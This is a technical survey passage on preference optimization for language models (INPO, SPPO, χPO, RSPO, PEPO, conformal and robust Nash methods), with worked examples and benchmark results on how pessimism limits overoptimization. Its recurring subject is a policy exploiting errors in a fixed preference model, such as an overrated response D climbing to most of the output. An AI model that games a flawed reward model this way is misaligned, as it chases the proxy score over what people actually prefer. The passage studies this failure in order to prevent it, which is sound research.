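The loss is the average of (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η))² over labelled pairs. Every win has the same target, 1/(2η), whether the winner is usually preferred or won by chance. This works because h is a difference between two per-response scores, so it can't fit each pair separately. Least squares averages a response's wins and losses over its opponents, which gives its win rate.

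The argument requires both responses in each pair to come from the current policy. A stored dataset doesn't meet this requirement after the first round, so INPO needs an oracle that can label new pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with such an oracle and bounded log-ratios, the last iterate converges to the Nash policy of the KL-regularized game. A model based on Llama-3-8B and trained with INPO scored 42.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0.

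### What happens when the preference model is fixed

SPPO's experiments are close to the offline setting because PairRM, a fixed preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, judged all the responses, though these were newly sampled for 60,000 prompts. SPPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 28.5% with Mistral-7B and 38.8% with Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues report that iterative DPO tends to get worse on other benchmarks as it optimizes the PairRM score, while SPPO's gains were consistent.

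However, nothing in the SPPO loss would prevent such a decline. The original labels don't appear in it, so the policy can fit its targets perfectly while moving towards responses that the preference model overrates. In the earlier example with the overrated response D, two rounds of the exact self-play update took D from 1% of the policy's output to 97%. Minimizing the SPPO loss exactly, with its approximate constant and the same η, raises D more slowly, to about 13% after one round and 59% after two.

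INPO's KL penalty stops this growth, but where it stops depends on β, not on how much data supports the win rate. D settles at 36% with β = 0.1 and at 97% with β = 0.05.

Some refinements don't help with this problem. The DNO experiments trained only on pairs with a large preference margin. This filter removes close calls when GPT-4 is the judge, but with a fixed model that overrates D, it would favour pairs containing D. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticizes SPPO's margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them by how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. Similarity doesn't measure coverage, because two responses can differ greatly in meaning and both be well covered, or both be unfamiliar.

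### The χPO loss

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the penalty. Their method, χPO, combines the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is half the average of

(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

over responses from the reference policy. The DPO identity still holds in a modified form:

r(y) = β·φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant, with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z in place of φ. The two functions are almost the same for responses that the policy has made rarer. Both are about −4.6 at a ratio of 0.01, but at a ratio of 100, log z is 4.6 and φ is 104.6. Under φ, a response therefore needs a far higher reward to justify a large increase in its probability. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and one very rare response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. The KL-regularized policy makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the policy with the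 combined penalty makes it about 9 times as likely.

The KL term is needed because, with the χ² divergence alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the identity then fails. The logarithm from the KL term rules this out, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any positive weight on that term.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the loss differs from DPO's in one line. It is the average of

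−log σ(βφ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − βφ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

with the difference inside the sigmoid clipped to a fixed range.

### Why a penalty on large ratios acts as pessimism

If the reference policy produced the data, a policy's coverage coefficient C equals 1 plus twice its χ² divergence. The table shows both penalties for a policy that always gives the same response.

| Reference probability of the response | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
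|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

From the first row to the last, the data become 100,000 times thinner, but the KL divergence only rises by a factor of 6.

The possible error in a fitted reward grows with C too. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from the data. The average error for a policy's own responses, measured relative to the reference policy, is then at most √C·ε. The χ² penalty grows in proportion to C, faster than this bound, so it eventually outweighs the error. The fitted reward minus the penalty can exceed the true reward by at most ε²/(2β) + β/2, however far the policy moves. χPO gets this protection from a formula and a single fitted model, without the adversarial search for the worst reward function that a pessimistic algorithm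 with an uncertainty set uses.

The earlier example with responses a₀ to a₃ shows the effect. Suppose none of the 1,000 comparisons includes a₁ or a₂, and the fit gives a₂ a reward of 1 instead of its true reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the DPO solution gives a₂ a probability of 96%, while the χPO solution gives the safe choice, a₀, a probability of 99%. DPO also lowers the probability of a₀ from 50% to 4%, although a₀ wins most of its comparisons. Researchers have often seen DPO reduce the probability of both responses in a pair, and in this example the lost probability goes to a response that appears in none of the comparisons.

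A better β narrows the difference between DPO and χPO. At β = 0.15, DPO outputs a₀ 94% of the time, so χPO's advantage in this example is mostly that it is less sensitive to a poor choice of β. Huang and colleagues show that the difference grows with the size of the dataset, because even with the best β for each method, DPO's error shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular alternative, fails in the same example.

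Their theorem for the Bradley–Terry version compares χPO's policy with any other policy, π*. With n comparisons, a suitable β and a class of |Π| policies, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(C*·log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, rewards range from 0 to R, and V limits the differences in implicit reward. The theorem therefore needs only single-policy coverage.

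For long text, though, few policies have a small C*. The coefficient applies to whole responses, and making a 100-token response 9 times as likely takes only about a 2% increase in each token's probability. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that χPO will match a policy that writes quite differently from the reference policy.

### Iterative χPO for general preferences

The version for general preferences first fits a preference model p̂ to the stored labels by minimizing the average of (1 − p̂(y_w, y_l))². It then samples pairs of unlabelled responses from the reference policy and starts self-play with π₁ = π_ref. Each round has two steps.

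1. The current policy π_t writes a response b to each prompt. The reward of any other response y is its margin against b, r_t(y) = 2p̂(y, b) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.
2. The next policy minimizes a squared loss over the unlabelled pairs.

To write the loss, let S_π(y) = βφ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the implicit reward of a policy, and let s set how strongly each round holds on to the previous policy. The loss is the average of

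((1 + s)·[S_π(y) − S_π(y')] − s·[S_t(y) − S_t(y')] − [r_t(y) − r_t(y')])²,

where S_t is the implicit reward of π_t. The algorithm clips the combination of the first two terms to the range from −4 to 4. After T rounds, it returns the uniform mixture of all its policies.

If the fit is perfect, then up to a constant

S_{t+1}(y) = (s·S_t(y) + r_t(y))/(1 + s).

The implicit reward is therefore a weighted average of the margins from past rounds. This average stays between −1 and 1, and through φ this limits how much more likely any response can become. In DNO and SPPO, the log-ratio to the reference policy is instead a sum over rounds, so the same error counts again in every round.

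In the example with D, the fitted model gives D a margin 0.8 higher than every other response's, whatever the current policy is. The difference in implicit reward can approach 0.8 but never exceed it. With β = 0.1, D's share of the output therefore stays below about 7%, however many rounds the algorithm runs. The policy's true win rate against the uniform mixture of A, B and C is then at least 48%. If the logarithm replaced φ, the limit on D's share would be 97%. That matches the INPO result at β = 0.05, because a margin difference is twice a win-rate difference. The 7% limit applies even if D is as good as the model predicts.

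### What the guarantee requires

The theorem for iterative χPO bounds the duality gap, here measured in margins, so a gap of 0.2 means that the best challenger wins 55% of comparisons. With n labelled comparisons, m unlabelled pairs, |Π| policies and |F| candidate preference functions, the gap is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all C ≥ 1, of

M(C) + C·(V·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||F|/δ)/√n).

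M(C) is the advantage a challenger gains by leaving the covered region, which contains the policies whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. It compares the learned policy's best challenger overall with its best challenger in that region. The bound is useful if some nearly optimal challenger is covered. In the game behind the impossibility theorem, M(C) stays large because the data policy never produces the responses a challenger would use.

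A developer can't check this local coverage condition in advance, because it depends on the policy that training produces. The proof also makes the following assumptions:

- The stored pairs come from the reference policy.
- The true preference function is among the candidates.
- The policy class contains the exact solution to every round's problem, for every possible current policy and candidate preference function.
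- The expression that the loss fits to margins never exceeds V in size.

For fixed C, the statistical error shrinks like 1/√n if m grows with n. Huang and colleagues say that about C/ε² comparisons are enough for a gap of ε when the data cover every policy, but their bound gives C²/ε². With 60,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled pairs, V = 2, δ = 0.05 and only 1,100 policies and 1,100 preference functions, the statistical term is about 0.15 at C = 1 and 1.5 at C = 10, ignoring the constant, while the largest possible gap is 2. The theorem's settings for this case also require 12,000 rounds of regression and a mixture of 12,000 policies.

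### Only the Bradley–Terry version has a language-model test

Huang and colleagues tested the one-line change to DPO, but not the iterative algorithm, on a language model. They used Pythia-1b for TL;DR summarization, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the average win rate and standard error over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
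| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the standard DPO setting, one pass with β = 0.05, χPO and DPO perform about equally. χPO does better with longer training or a smaller β, where DPO collapses. Some of this advantage is expected, because the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty, and its policy did stay closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each method. The best scores in the table differ by less than their standard errors, so the experiment is evidence that χPO is more robust, but not that its best score is higher. It also doesn't test the self-play algorithm or its preference model.

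### Regularized self-play

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty λR(π, π_ref) to the SPPO loss to stop the policy from drifting far from the reference policy over several rounds. This approach is more flexible because the developer can choose the divergence R.

The tested divergences include reverse KL, the usual KL(π‖π_ref), and forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Stronger forward KL shortened responses, while reverse KL improved the raw win rate. Combining the two worked best on Mistral-7B. With tuned penalties, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4% on Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama-3-8B, and from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma-2B.

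These are substantial gains on two of the three models, but the regularizer has no pessimism guarantee. Tang and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game for a given preference model. The theorem doesn't cover the difference between that preference model and people's true preferences. In the example with D, a policy could converge to this equilibrium and still answer D 97% of the time.

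The convergence theorem also requires R to curve at least as strongly as the divergence that limits each step, which is reverse KL in the practical loss. Reverse KL meets this condition, and so would χPO's combined penalty. Forward KL on its own fails it at any policy that raises two or more responses above their reference probabilities.

Forward KL also does little to discourage unfamiliar responses. It penalizes a policy for making the reference policy's usual responses less likely, not for adding new ones. If a policy gives half its probability to one rare response and halves the probability of every other response, its forward KL is about 0.69, whether the rare response had a reference probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The χ² divergence would be about a thousand times larger in the one-in-a-billion case.

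### Distance from the wrong policy

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) argues that staying close to the starting model does not provide enough pessimism, and includes χPO in this criticism. The paper assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and allows the data to come from a different model than the one being trained.

The counterexample for χPO has three responses with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The policy gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The starting model is already the best policy in this class and gives the bad response 16% of the time. All but about one of the N comparisons are between the two good responses. There is at least a 10% chance that the bad response appears exactly once and wins. In that case, χPO with β up to 1/3 raises the bad response's score to its maximum, even if the algorithm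 is given the correct scores of the two good responses. All three responses then have probability 1/3, and the expected reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67.

The final policy is still close to the starting model, with a coverage coefficient of about 1.2 relative to it. Relative to the data, the coefficient is over 200 when N = 1,000. χPO penalizes the coefficient relative to the starting model, but how reliable the labels are depends on the coefficient relative to the data.

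As Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge, this doesn't contradict the χPO theorem, because the theorem assumes that the data come from the starting model. If they did, the bad response would appear in about 29% of comparisons, and one lucky win would hardly matter. The counterexample also violates the assumption that the policy class contains the ideal regularized policy. At β = 1/3, that policy gives the bad response about 2% of the time, while every policy in the class gives it at least 16% of the time.

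The objection therefore concerns the theorem's scope, which matters in practice because developers often train on public datasets of other models' responses. The example with D has the same mismatch between the reference policy and the data policy. If a reference policy that produced D 1% of the time had generated the responses, D would have appeared in about 1,200 of 60,000 comparisons, and the preference model would have learned that D usually loses. Measuring the χ² divergence from the data policy would address the mismatch, but it requires the probabilities that the data policy gave to its responses, which public datasets rarely include.

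A good response can also look bad by chance. Suppose the starting model already favours the best response, but the data include it only once, in a comparison that it happens to lose. DPO, χPO and several other methods then make the model worse. More pessimism about rare responses wouldn't help, because the best response is itself rare in the data.

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each of the two problems. Their POWER loss trains against an adversarial reward, as SPAC does, but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Under regularity conditions on the reward class, the adversary reduces to an imitation term on the preferred responses. The guarantee compares POWER with the best policy the data cover, wherever the data came from. For the second problem, the full method, POWER-DL, gradually changes the labels to agree with the model's current preferences. Rarely compared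 pairs then stop affecting training before they have changed the model much. Both the loss and its guarantee depend on a Bradley–Terry reward.

### χPO with borrowed data

Their experiments with Llama-3-8B roughly test whether the source of the data matters. Some runs used existing preference datasets, HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. Others started from the instruction-tuned Llama model, sampled several of its responses to each of the same prompts, and kept the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores. The SPPO runs used an offline version of the algorithm.

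| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| SPPO | 26.2% | 16.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO matches or slightly beats DPO when the data come from the starting model, and does much worse when they don't. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, χPO even had the highest score of all methods in the HelpSteer2 runs with the model's own responses, at 35.8% against 34.8% for POWER-DL. The pattern fits the theorem's assumption about the data, although the starting models also differ between the two kinds of run, and keeping only the best and worst samples isn't the random sampling that the theorem describes.

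The low scores on existing datasets are more likely due to weak starting models than to the failure in the counterexample. Good responses from other models are probably improbable under a weak starting model, so learning to write like them would require the large probability ratios that χPO penalizes most. In the counterexample, χPO moves a good starting model towards a bad response, whereas in these runs it improved weak starting models, but by less than DPO did.

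## Can disagreement among preference models serve as the penalty?

χPO penalizes distance from the starting model, which is a poor guide to what the labels support when other models wrote the responses. An ensemble measures uncertainty more directly. A developer trains several preference models on the same dataset, each on a different random sample of the comparisons or from a different random seed. If the data settle a comparison, the models should make similar predictions. If the predictions differ, the data probably don't settle it, and the policy's score goes down.

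### How an ensemble scores a comparison

Suppose four models estimate the probability that A beats B as 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. One pessimistic score is the minimum, 0.4. Another is the mean minus k standard deviations. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.187, so k = 1 gives a score of 0.513. A larger k makes this second score more pessimistic. With L models, k = √(L − 1) guarantees that it never exceeds the minimum. For four models, this k is about 1.73, which gives a score of 0.376.

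The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to single comparisons or to the policy as a whole. Suppose one model gives A a 90% chance against B and a 50% chance against C, while a second model gives 50% and 90%. The policy always answers A, and its rival answers B half the time and C the other half. Taking the minimum for each comparison gives the policy a score of 50%. But each model predicts an overall win rate of 70%, so taking the minimum of the overall win rates gives 70%. The per-comparison score is more pessimistic because it can use a different model for every pair. It is also easier to compute, since a training step needs only one sampled pair.

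### What the penalty does to self-play

For B over A, the four models give 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is again 0.187, so the penalized score is 0.113. The two penalized scores add up to 0.626 instead of 1, because the penalty is subtracted from both. As with worst-case win rates, the game is no longer constant-sum, so the justification for single-policy self-play no longer holds.

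A developer could run single-policy self-play on the penalized scores anyway, but the result would depend on where training starts. If the score is the minimum across the models, A gets 0.4 against B, and B gets 0.1 against A. Each response gets 0.5 against itself, because every model scores that as a tie. If the policy answers A with probability a, then A's average score against the policy is 0.4 + 0.1a and B's is 0.5 − 0.4a. A scores higher only if a is above 0.2, so a policy that starts with less than 20% on A moves towards B, although three of the four models prefer A. Neither always answering A nor always answering B solves the penalized game. The policy with the highest worst-case score answers A 80% of the time and guarantees 0.42, while always answering A guarantees 0.40.

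One repair is to train a separate rival. This restores the intended game, but it also brings back the problem from the three-response example, where a rival with an unfamiliar response forces the policy to hedge. The ensemble disagrees about such a comparison even if the policy's own response is familiar, so the policy is penalized for its rival's unfamiliar response. Keeping the rival's responses close to the data reduces this effect.

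Another repair is to use a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy, and maximize the penalized win rate against it. This turns the game into an ordinary optimization problem, but it gives up the protection against preference cycles, because a policy trained to beat the reference policy may still lose badly to another policy.

A third repair keeps single-policy self-play by charging each response for its own uncertainty. Let p̄ be the ensemble's mean prediction, and let u(y) be its average standard deviation when it compares y with responses from the reference policy. The payoff for y against y' becomes

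p̄(y, y') − k·u(y) + k·u(y').

The payoffs for the two directions now add up to 1 because the penalties cancel, as the KL penalties do in the preference game. If the ensemble gives D an 80% chance of beating A, with u(D) = 0.25, u(A) = 0.02 and k = 2, then D's payoff against A is 0.34. This is below 0.5, so self-play moves away from D.

The equilibrium policy of this game is also guaranteed a payoff of at least 1/2 against every rival. If the error in p̄(y, y') is never larger than k·u(y) + k·u(y'), the policy's own uncertainty cancels, and its true win rate is at least 1/2 − 2k·u(π'), where u(π') is the rival's average uncertainty. With k = 1, this lower bound is 46% against a rival with uncertainty 0.02 and 10% against one with uncertainty 0.2. As in the restricted game of Gupta and colleagues, the guarantee is strong only against familiar rivals.

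The assumption about errors is the weak point, because training an ensemble does not ensure that the assumption holds. The evidence for pairwise ensembles in language-model self-play is also limited and indirect. Most related methods assume a Bradley–Terry reward, and the one that allows general preferences builds its uncertainty set around a single preference model.

### Avoiding disagreement and seeking it out

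*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement about comparisons in control problems, where an agent has a stored set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) without rewards. Its method, Sim-OPRL, can ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories. Sim-OPRL assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and keeps a confidence set of reward functions that fit the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. It measures the uncertainty of a comparison as the largest difference between the win probabilities that any two of these functions predict.

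In this setting, disagreement serves as a penalty when the agent chooses a policy, but it makes a comparison more attractive when the agent chooses which preferences to collect. To choose a policy, the agent subtracts the uncertainty of each trajectory's reward from the estimated reward, along with a similar penalty for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. To choose which preferences to collect, it favors comparisons with high disagreement because the answers are informative. Sim-OPRL collects preferences between trajectories simulated with a learned model of the environment, and Pace and colleagues report that this works better than using stored trajectories.

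The theorem for questions about stored trajectories gives an error bound with two parts. The part from the reward estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers. The part from the environment model depends only on the stored trajectories, so further questions can't reduce it. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons never worsens the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

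Sim-OPRL collects new preference labels, so it falls outside the offline setting. If its confidence set wrongly penalizes a good trajectory, the agent can request a label for it. An ensemble trained on a fixed dataset can't correct its errors this way.

### Uncertainty margins in direct losses

A direct loss can include the penalty without a separate scoring step. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove that a conservative reward estimate makes learning from a fixed dataset sample-efficient, and they derive versions of this pessimism for PPO and DPO. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences with a reward linear in known features. Their main language-model experiments use iterative training with new labels and pseudo-labels.

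Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a reward model with an uncertainty estimate u(y) and maximize r(y) − u(y) with the usual KL penalty. The DPO identity then gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + u(y) + constant.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model adds a margin, u(y_w) − u(y_l), inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. For example, if A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, ordinary DPO fits an implicit reward gap of 0.85. With u(A) = 0.5 and u(B) = 0.1, the fitted gap falls to 0.45, so the policy favours A less strongly.

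The same subtraction works in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared loss. IPO fits the difference in log-ratios to a target of 1/(2β), and an uncertainty penalty lowers this target by (u(y_w) − u(y_l))/β. Unlike DPO, IPO maximizes a win rate and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, so u could come from pairwise models. Houliston and colleagues extend their penalties to IPO but take the uncertainty from reward models.

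The margin is zero when the two responses are equally uncertain. Houliston and colleagues see this as a weakness and prefer to multiply the reward by e^(−u(y)/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the loss, this change multiplies each response's implicit reward by e^(u(y)/τ).

Multiplication shrinks rewards towards zero, so it lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones. An uncertain response with a reward of −2 might end up with −1, which is optimistic. The data don't determine the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward, so whether the penalty is pessimistic depends on an arbitrary choice. The normalizing constant Z also no longer cancels, but the loss omits it on the grounds that it is probably close to 1.

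Multiplying the implicit rewards by e^(u/τ) can strengthen the updates on uncertain pairs, although Houliston and colleagues intend it to weaken them. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so at first the factor enlarges the gradient. With a factor of 1.3 for both responses, the gradient stays larger than DPO's until the implicit reward gap reaches about 1.1, after which the penalty slows training.

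Houliston and colleagues tested these losses on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They estimated uncertainty with five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a random 90% of the comparisons. On 500 test prompts, the average reward was −0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best additive penalty and 0.099 for the best multiplicative one, with standard errors of about 0.011. The dataset's preferred responses scored 0.306.

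The multiplicative penalty therefore made a measurable difference, but the same five-model reward ensemble supplied the penalty and scored the results. The ensemble predicted only 67% of held-out labels correctly, and a policy that exploited errors shared by all five models would have scored well in this test.

Both kinds of margin also omit responses that are absent from the data, which cause the most trouble in overoptimization. The loss uses u(y) only for responses in stored pairs, so if D never occurs in the data, no term contains u(D), however strongly the models disagree about it.

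### Combining policies instead of preference models

An ensemble of policies can penalize any response while generating it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) uses this idea in PEPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. PEPO splits the comparisons into L disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen base model and differ only in their small adapters.

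The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, after an adjustment that puts the members' implicit rewards on a common zero point. Suppose, ignoring the adjustment, that three members give A, B and D these probabilities:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Member 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
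| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| PEPO | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Only the third member favours D, so the combined policy rarely produces D. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one member, then accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response divided by the probability the drawn member gives it. In this example PEPO accepts 75% of draws, and it accepts fewer as the members' answers diverge. Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that combines the members' probabilities one token at a time.

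Unlike χPO, PEPO needs no knowledge of the data policy. In a test with three responses, Barla and colleagues gave the best response 93% of the data but a reference probability of 0.025%. χPO treated this response as unreliable and chose a worse one. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data.

The theorem for PEPO requires only single-policy coverage, but it applies to finite lists of prompts and responses. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for text. The theorem also requires a large ensemble. For a single prompt with 20 possible responses, the formula gives 32 members at 95% confidence, while the experiment of that size worked best with three. The theory also sets the change to the DPO loss by counting repeated comparisons of the same pair, but preference datasets for language models rarely contain these.

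In the language-model experiments, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose for a few passes over the data and then fell. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, using three ensemble members for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. The win rates at each method's best checkpoint were as follows.

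| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

These are the strongest language-model results for an ensemble penalty, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from pessimism. The alternatives in the table are single models, and averaging several models often helps by itself. Barla and colleagues also tried the mean minus η standard deviations in place of the minimum. The theory for three members requires η = √2, but they found that a value such as 0.1, which is close to a plain average, worked better. Comparing the penalized ensemble with the average of the same members would separate the effect of pessimism from that of averaging.

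### Conformal uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement has no fixed relation to the size of the actual error. Conformal prediction tries to provide one by checking a model's predictions against labels it didn't train on. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data under a Bradley–Terry model or its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model.

The method first trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled comparisons. It then records how improbable each remaining label is under the pilot policy and sets a threshold that all but a fraction γ of these labels meet. The prediction set for a new pair contains every outcome that meets the threshold, which might be "A wins" alone or both "A wins" and "B wins".

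The next step converts this prediction set into a set of reward differences, keeping every difference under which the outcome falls in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. The method then trains the final policy on unlabelled pairs, assuming the worst reward difference in each pair's set.

With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the required probability is 0.75. If the prediction set contains only "A wins", the worst case is that A wins exactly 75% of the time, and the best policy has an implicit reward gap of 1.10 in A's favour. If the set contains both outcomes, every reward difference is possible. The best policy for the worst case then has a gap of zero, so it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the pair.

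If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the set contains the true reward difference with probability at least 1 − α. If it's wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ), where Δ is the average gap between the true label probabilities and those that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the true rewards. With the numbers above, a Δ of 0.05 raises the bound from 20% to 40%. The guarantee also holds only on average over pairs like those in the calibration data, so it doesn't extend to unusual responses that a policy learns to write.

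Another difficulty is that conformal sets react to noisy labels as well as to missing data. Suppose A wins 70% of the time in every pair, and the pilot policy knows this exactly. A prediction set that holds for 95% of labels must include both outcomes, so the final policy learns nothing from the comparisons, however many there are. It learns something only if γ is at least 0.3 and α is more than twice γ, which lowers the set's guaranteed coverage to less than 40%. An ensemble would behave differently, because models that all estimate 70% don't disagree.

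Liu and colleagues prove that the uncertainty sets can cause a bias that remains however many unlabelled pairs the method uses, if the calibration sample and coverage levels stay fixed.

Their main experiment used rankings of six responses, which carry more information than single comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, their method produced prediction sets 2.78% smaller than DPO's at the same requested coverage. It ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. These numbers measure how well the policy predicts rankings, not whether it writes better responses.

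### Robust Nash Alignment

The methods so far all rely on a scalar reward, except for the IPO loss. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, allow general preferences. They use the unrestricted pessimistic game, in which an adversary picks both the rival and the preference function, but with a different uncertainty set. The set contains every preference function p for which the sum over all pairs of

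p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))

is at most ρ, where p̂ is the fitted preference function. The radius ρ is a budget that the adversary can divide among the pairs. Overturning a 52% preference costs less than 0.001, while bringing a 90% preference down to 50% costs about 0.51.

This set guards against what Ahmed and colleagues call fragile consensus, where a policy relies on preferences so narrow that a small error would reverse them. The set doesn't measure coverage, because it allows the same change to a prediction whether a thousand labels support it or none.

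In the example with D, the fitted model gives D a 90% chance against A, B and C, while the true probability is 20%. The set contains the true preferences only if its radius ρ is at least 4.1. With a radius that large, the adversary could instead make the favoured response lose every time in all three pairs of the 0.7 cycle, which requires a radius of only 3.6. No single radius therefore allows enough pessimism about D without allowing too much about the familiar responses. The uncertainty set of Gupta and colleagues avoids this by using the likelihood of the data, which falls more when frequently compared pairs are changed.

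The game is hard to solve because the harm from a changed preference depends on how often the rival uses the response, and the best rival depends on the changed preferences. Minimizing over the rival and the preference function together is a nonconvex problem, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-hard in general.

The algorithm replaces the hard budget with a weighted penalty for changing preferences, which produces a four-player game. One policy maximizes the payoff, a rival policy and a preference function minimize it, and the fourth player, the penalty weight, rises when the preference function exceeds its budget. All four take gradient steps at once. Each step extrapolates from the last two gradients, which reduces the cycling that simple simultaneous updates can cause.

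For a finite list of responses, the average policy's worst-case payoff after T steps falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times 1/√T plus a second error term. The second term arises because the Lagrange multiplier must stay large enough to make the four-player game convex. This term is at least ρ/(4β), where ρ is the radius and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The paper's small games use a β of 0.05, so a radius of 0.2 gives an error term of 1, as large as the whole range of win rates. A stronger assumption about the multiplier removes this term. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee.

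The small games contain 60 cycles of three responses, each with one narrow preference of about 52% to 54% and two clear ones. The comparison method, NashMD, solves the game for the fitted preferences without accounting for their uncertainty. When the test radius matched the training radius, the robust policy had a better worst-case payoff than NashMD in all 60 games. The average gain was 0.016 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.049 at 0.4. But policies trained at 0.4 did worse than NashMD in every game when the test radius was only 0.05.

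A second experiment used 8,000 prompts from film reviews, with eight possible continuations each and three simulated groups of annotators. The fitted preferences were the average of the three groups' preferences, and the test mixtures weighted the groups differently. The robust policy was preferable to NashMD's under at least 77% of these mixtures for every combination of radii in the main table, though this percentage doesn't measure the size of the advantage. A larger training radius again gave no benefit.

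The language-model experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts. PairRM supplied the fitted preferences, and a small additional network learned the adversary's changes to them. Three larger language models not used in training then compared the summaries with those of a model trained with NashMD. The table gives the robust model's win rates on 1,000 posts.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 judge | Gemma-4 judge | Nemotron-3 judge |
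|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust model won five of the six comparisons and tied the other. The best radius depends on the judge, so a developer with only the fixed dataset has no obvious way to choose it. NashMD trains against a mixture of the policy and the reference policy, while the robust method trains a separate opponent, and some of the improvement may come from that difference.

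The experiment also measured cycles, which is rarely done. Among real model summaries, 1.4% of triples formed a cycle under PairRM, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit differed from PairRM's win probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average. PairRM is a model, so these figures don't establish how often people's preferences cycle, but they suggest that most of the benefit in this task came from something other than handling cycles.

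### When all the models are wrong together

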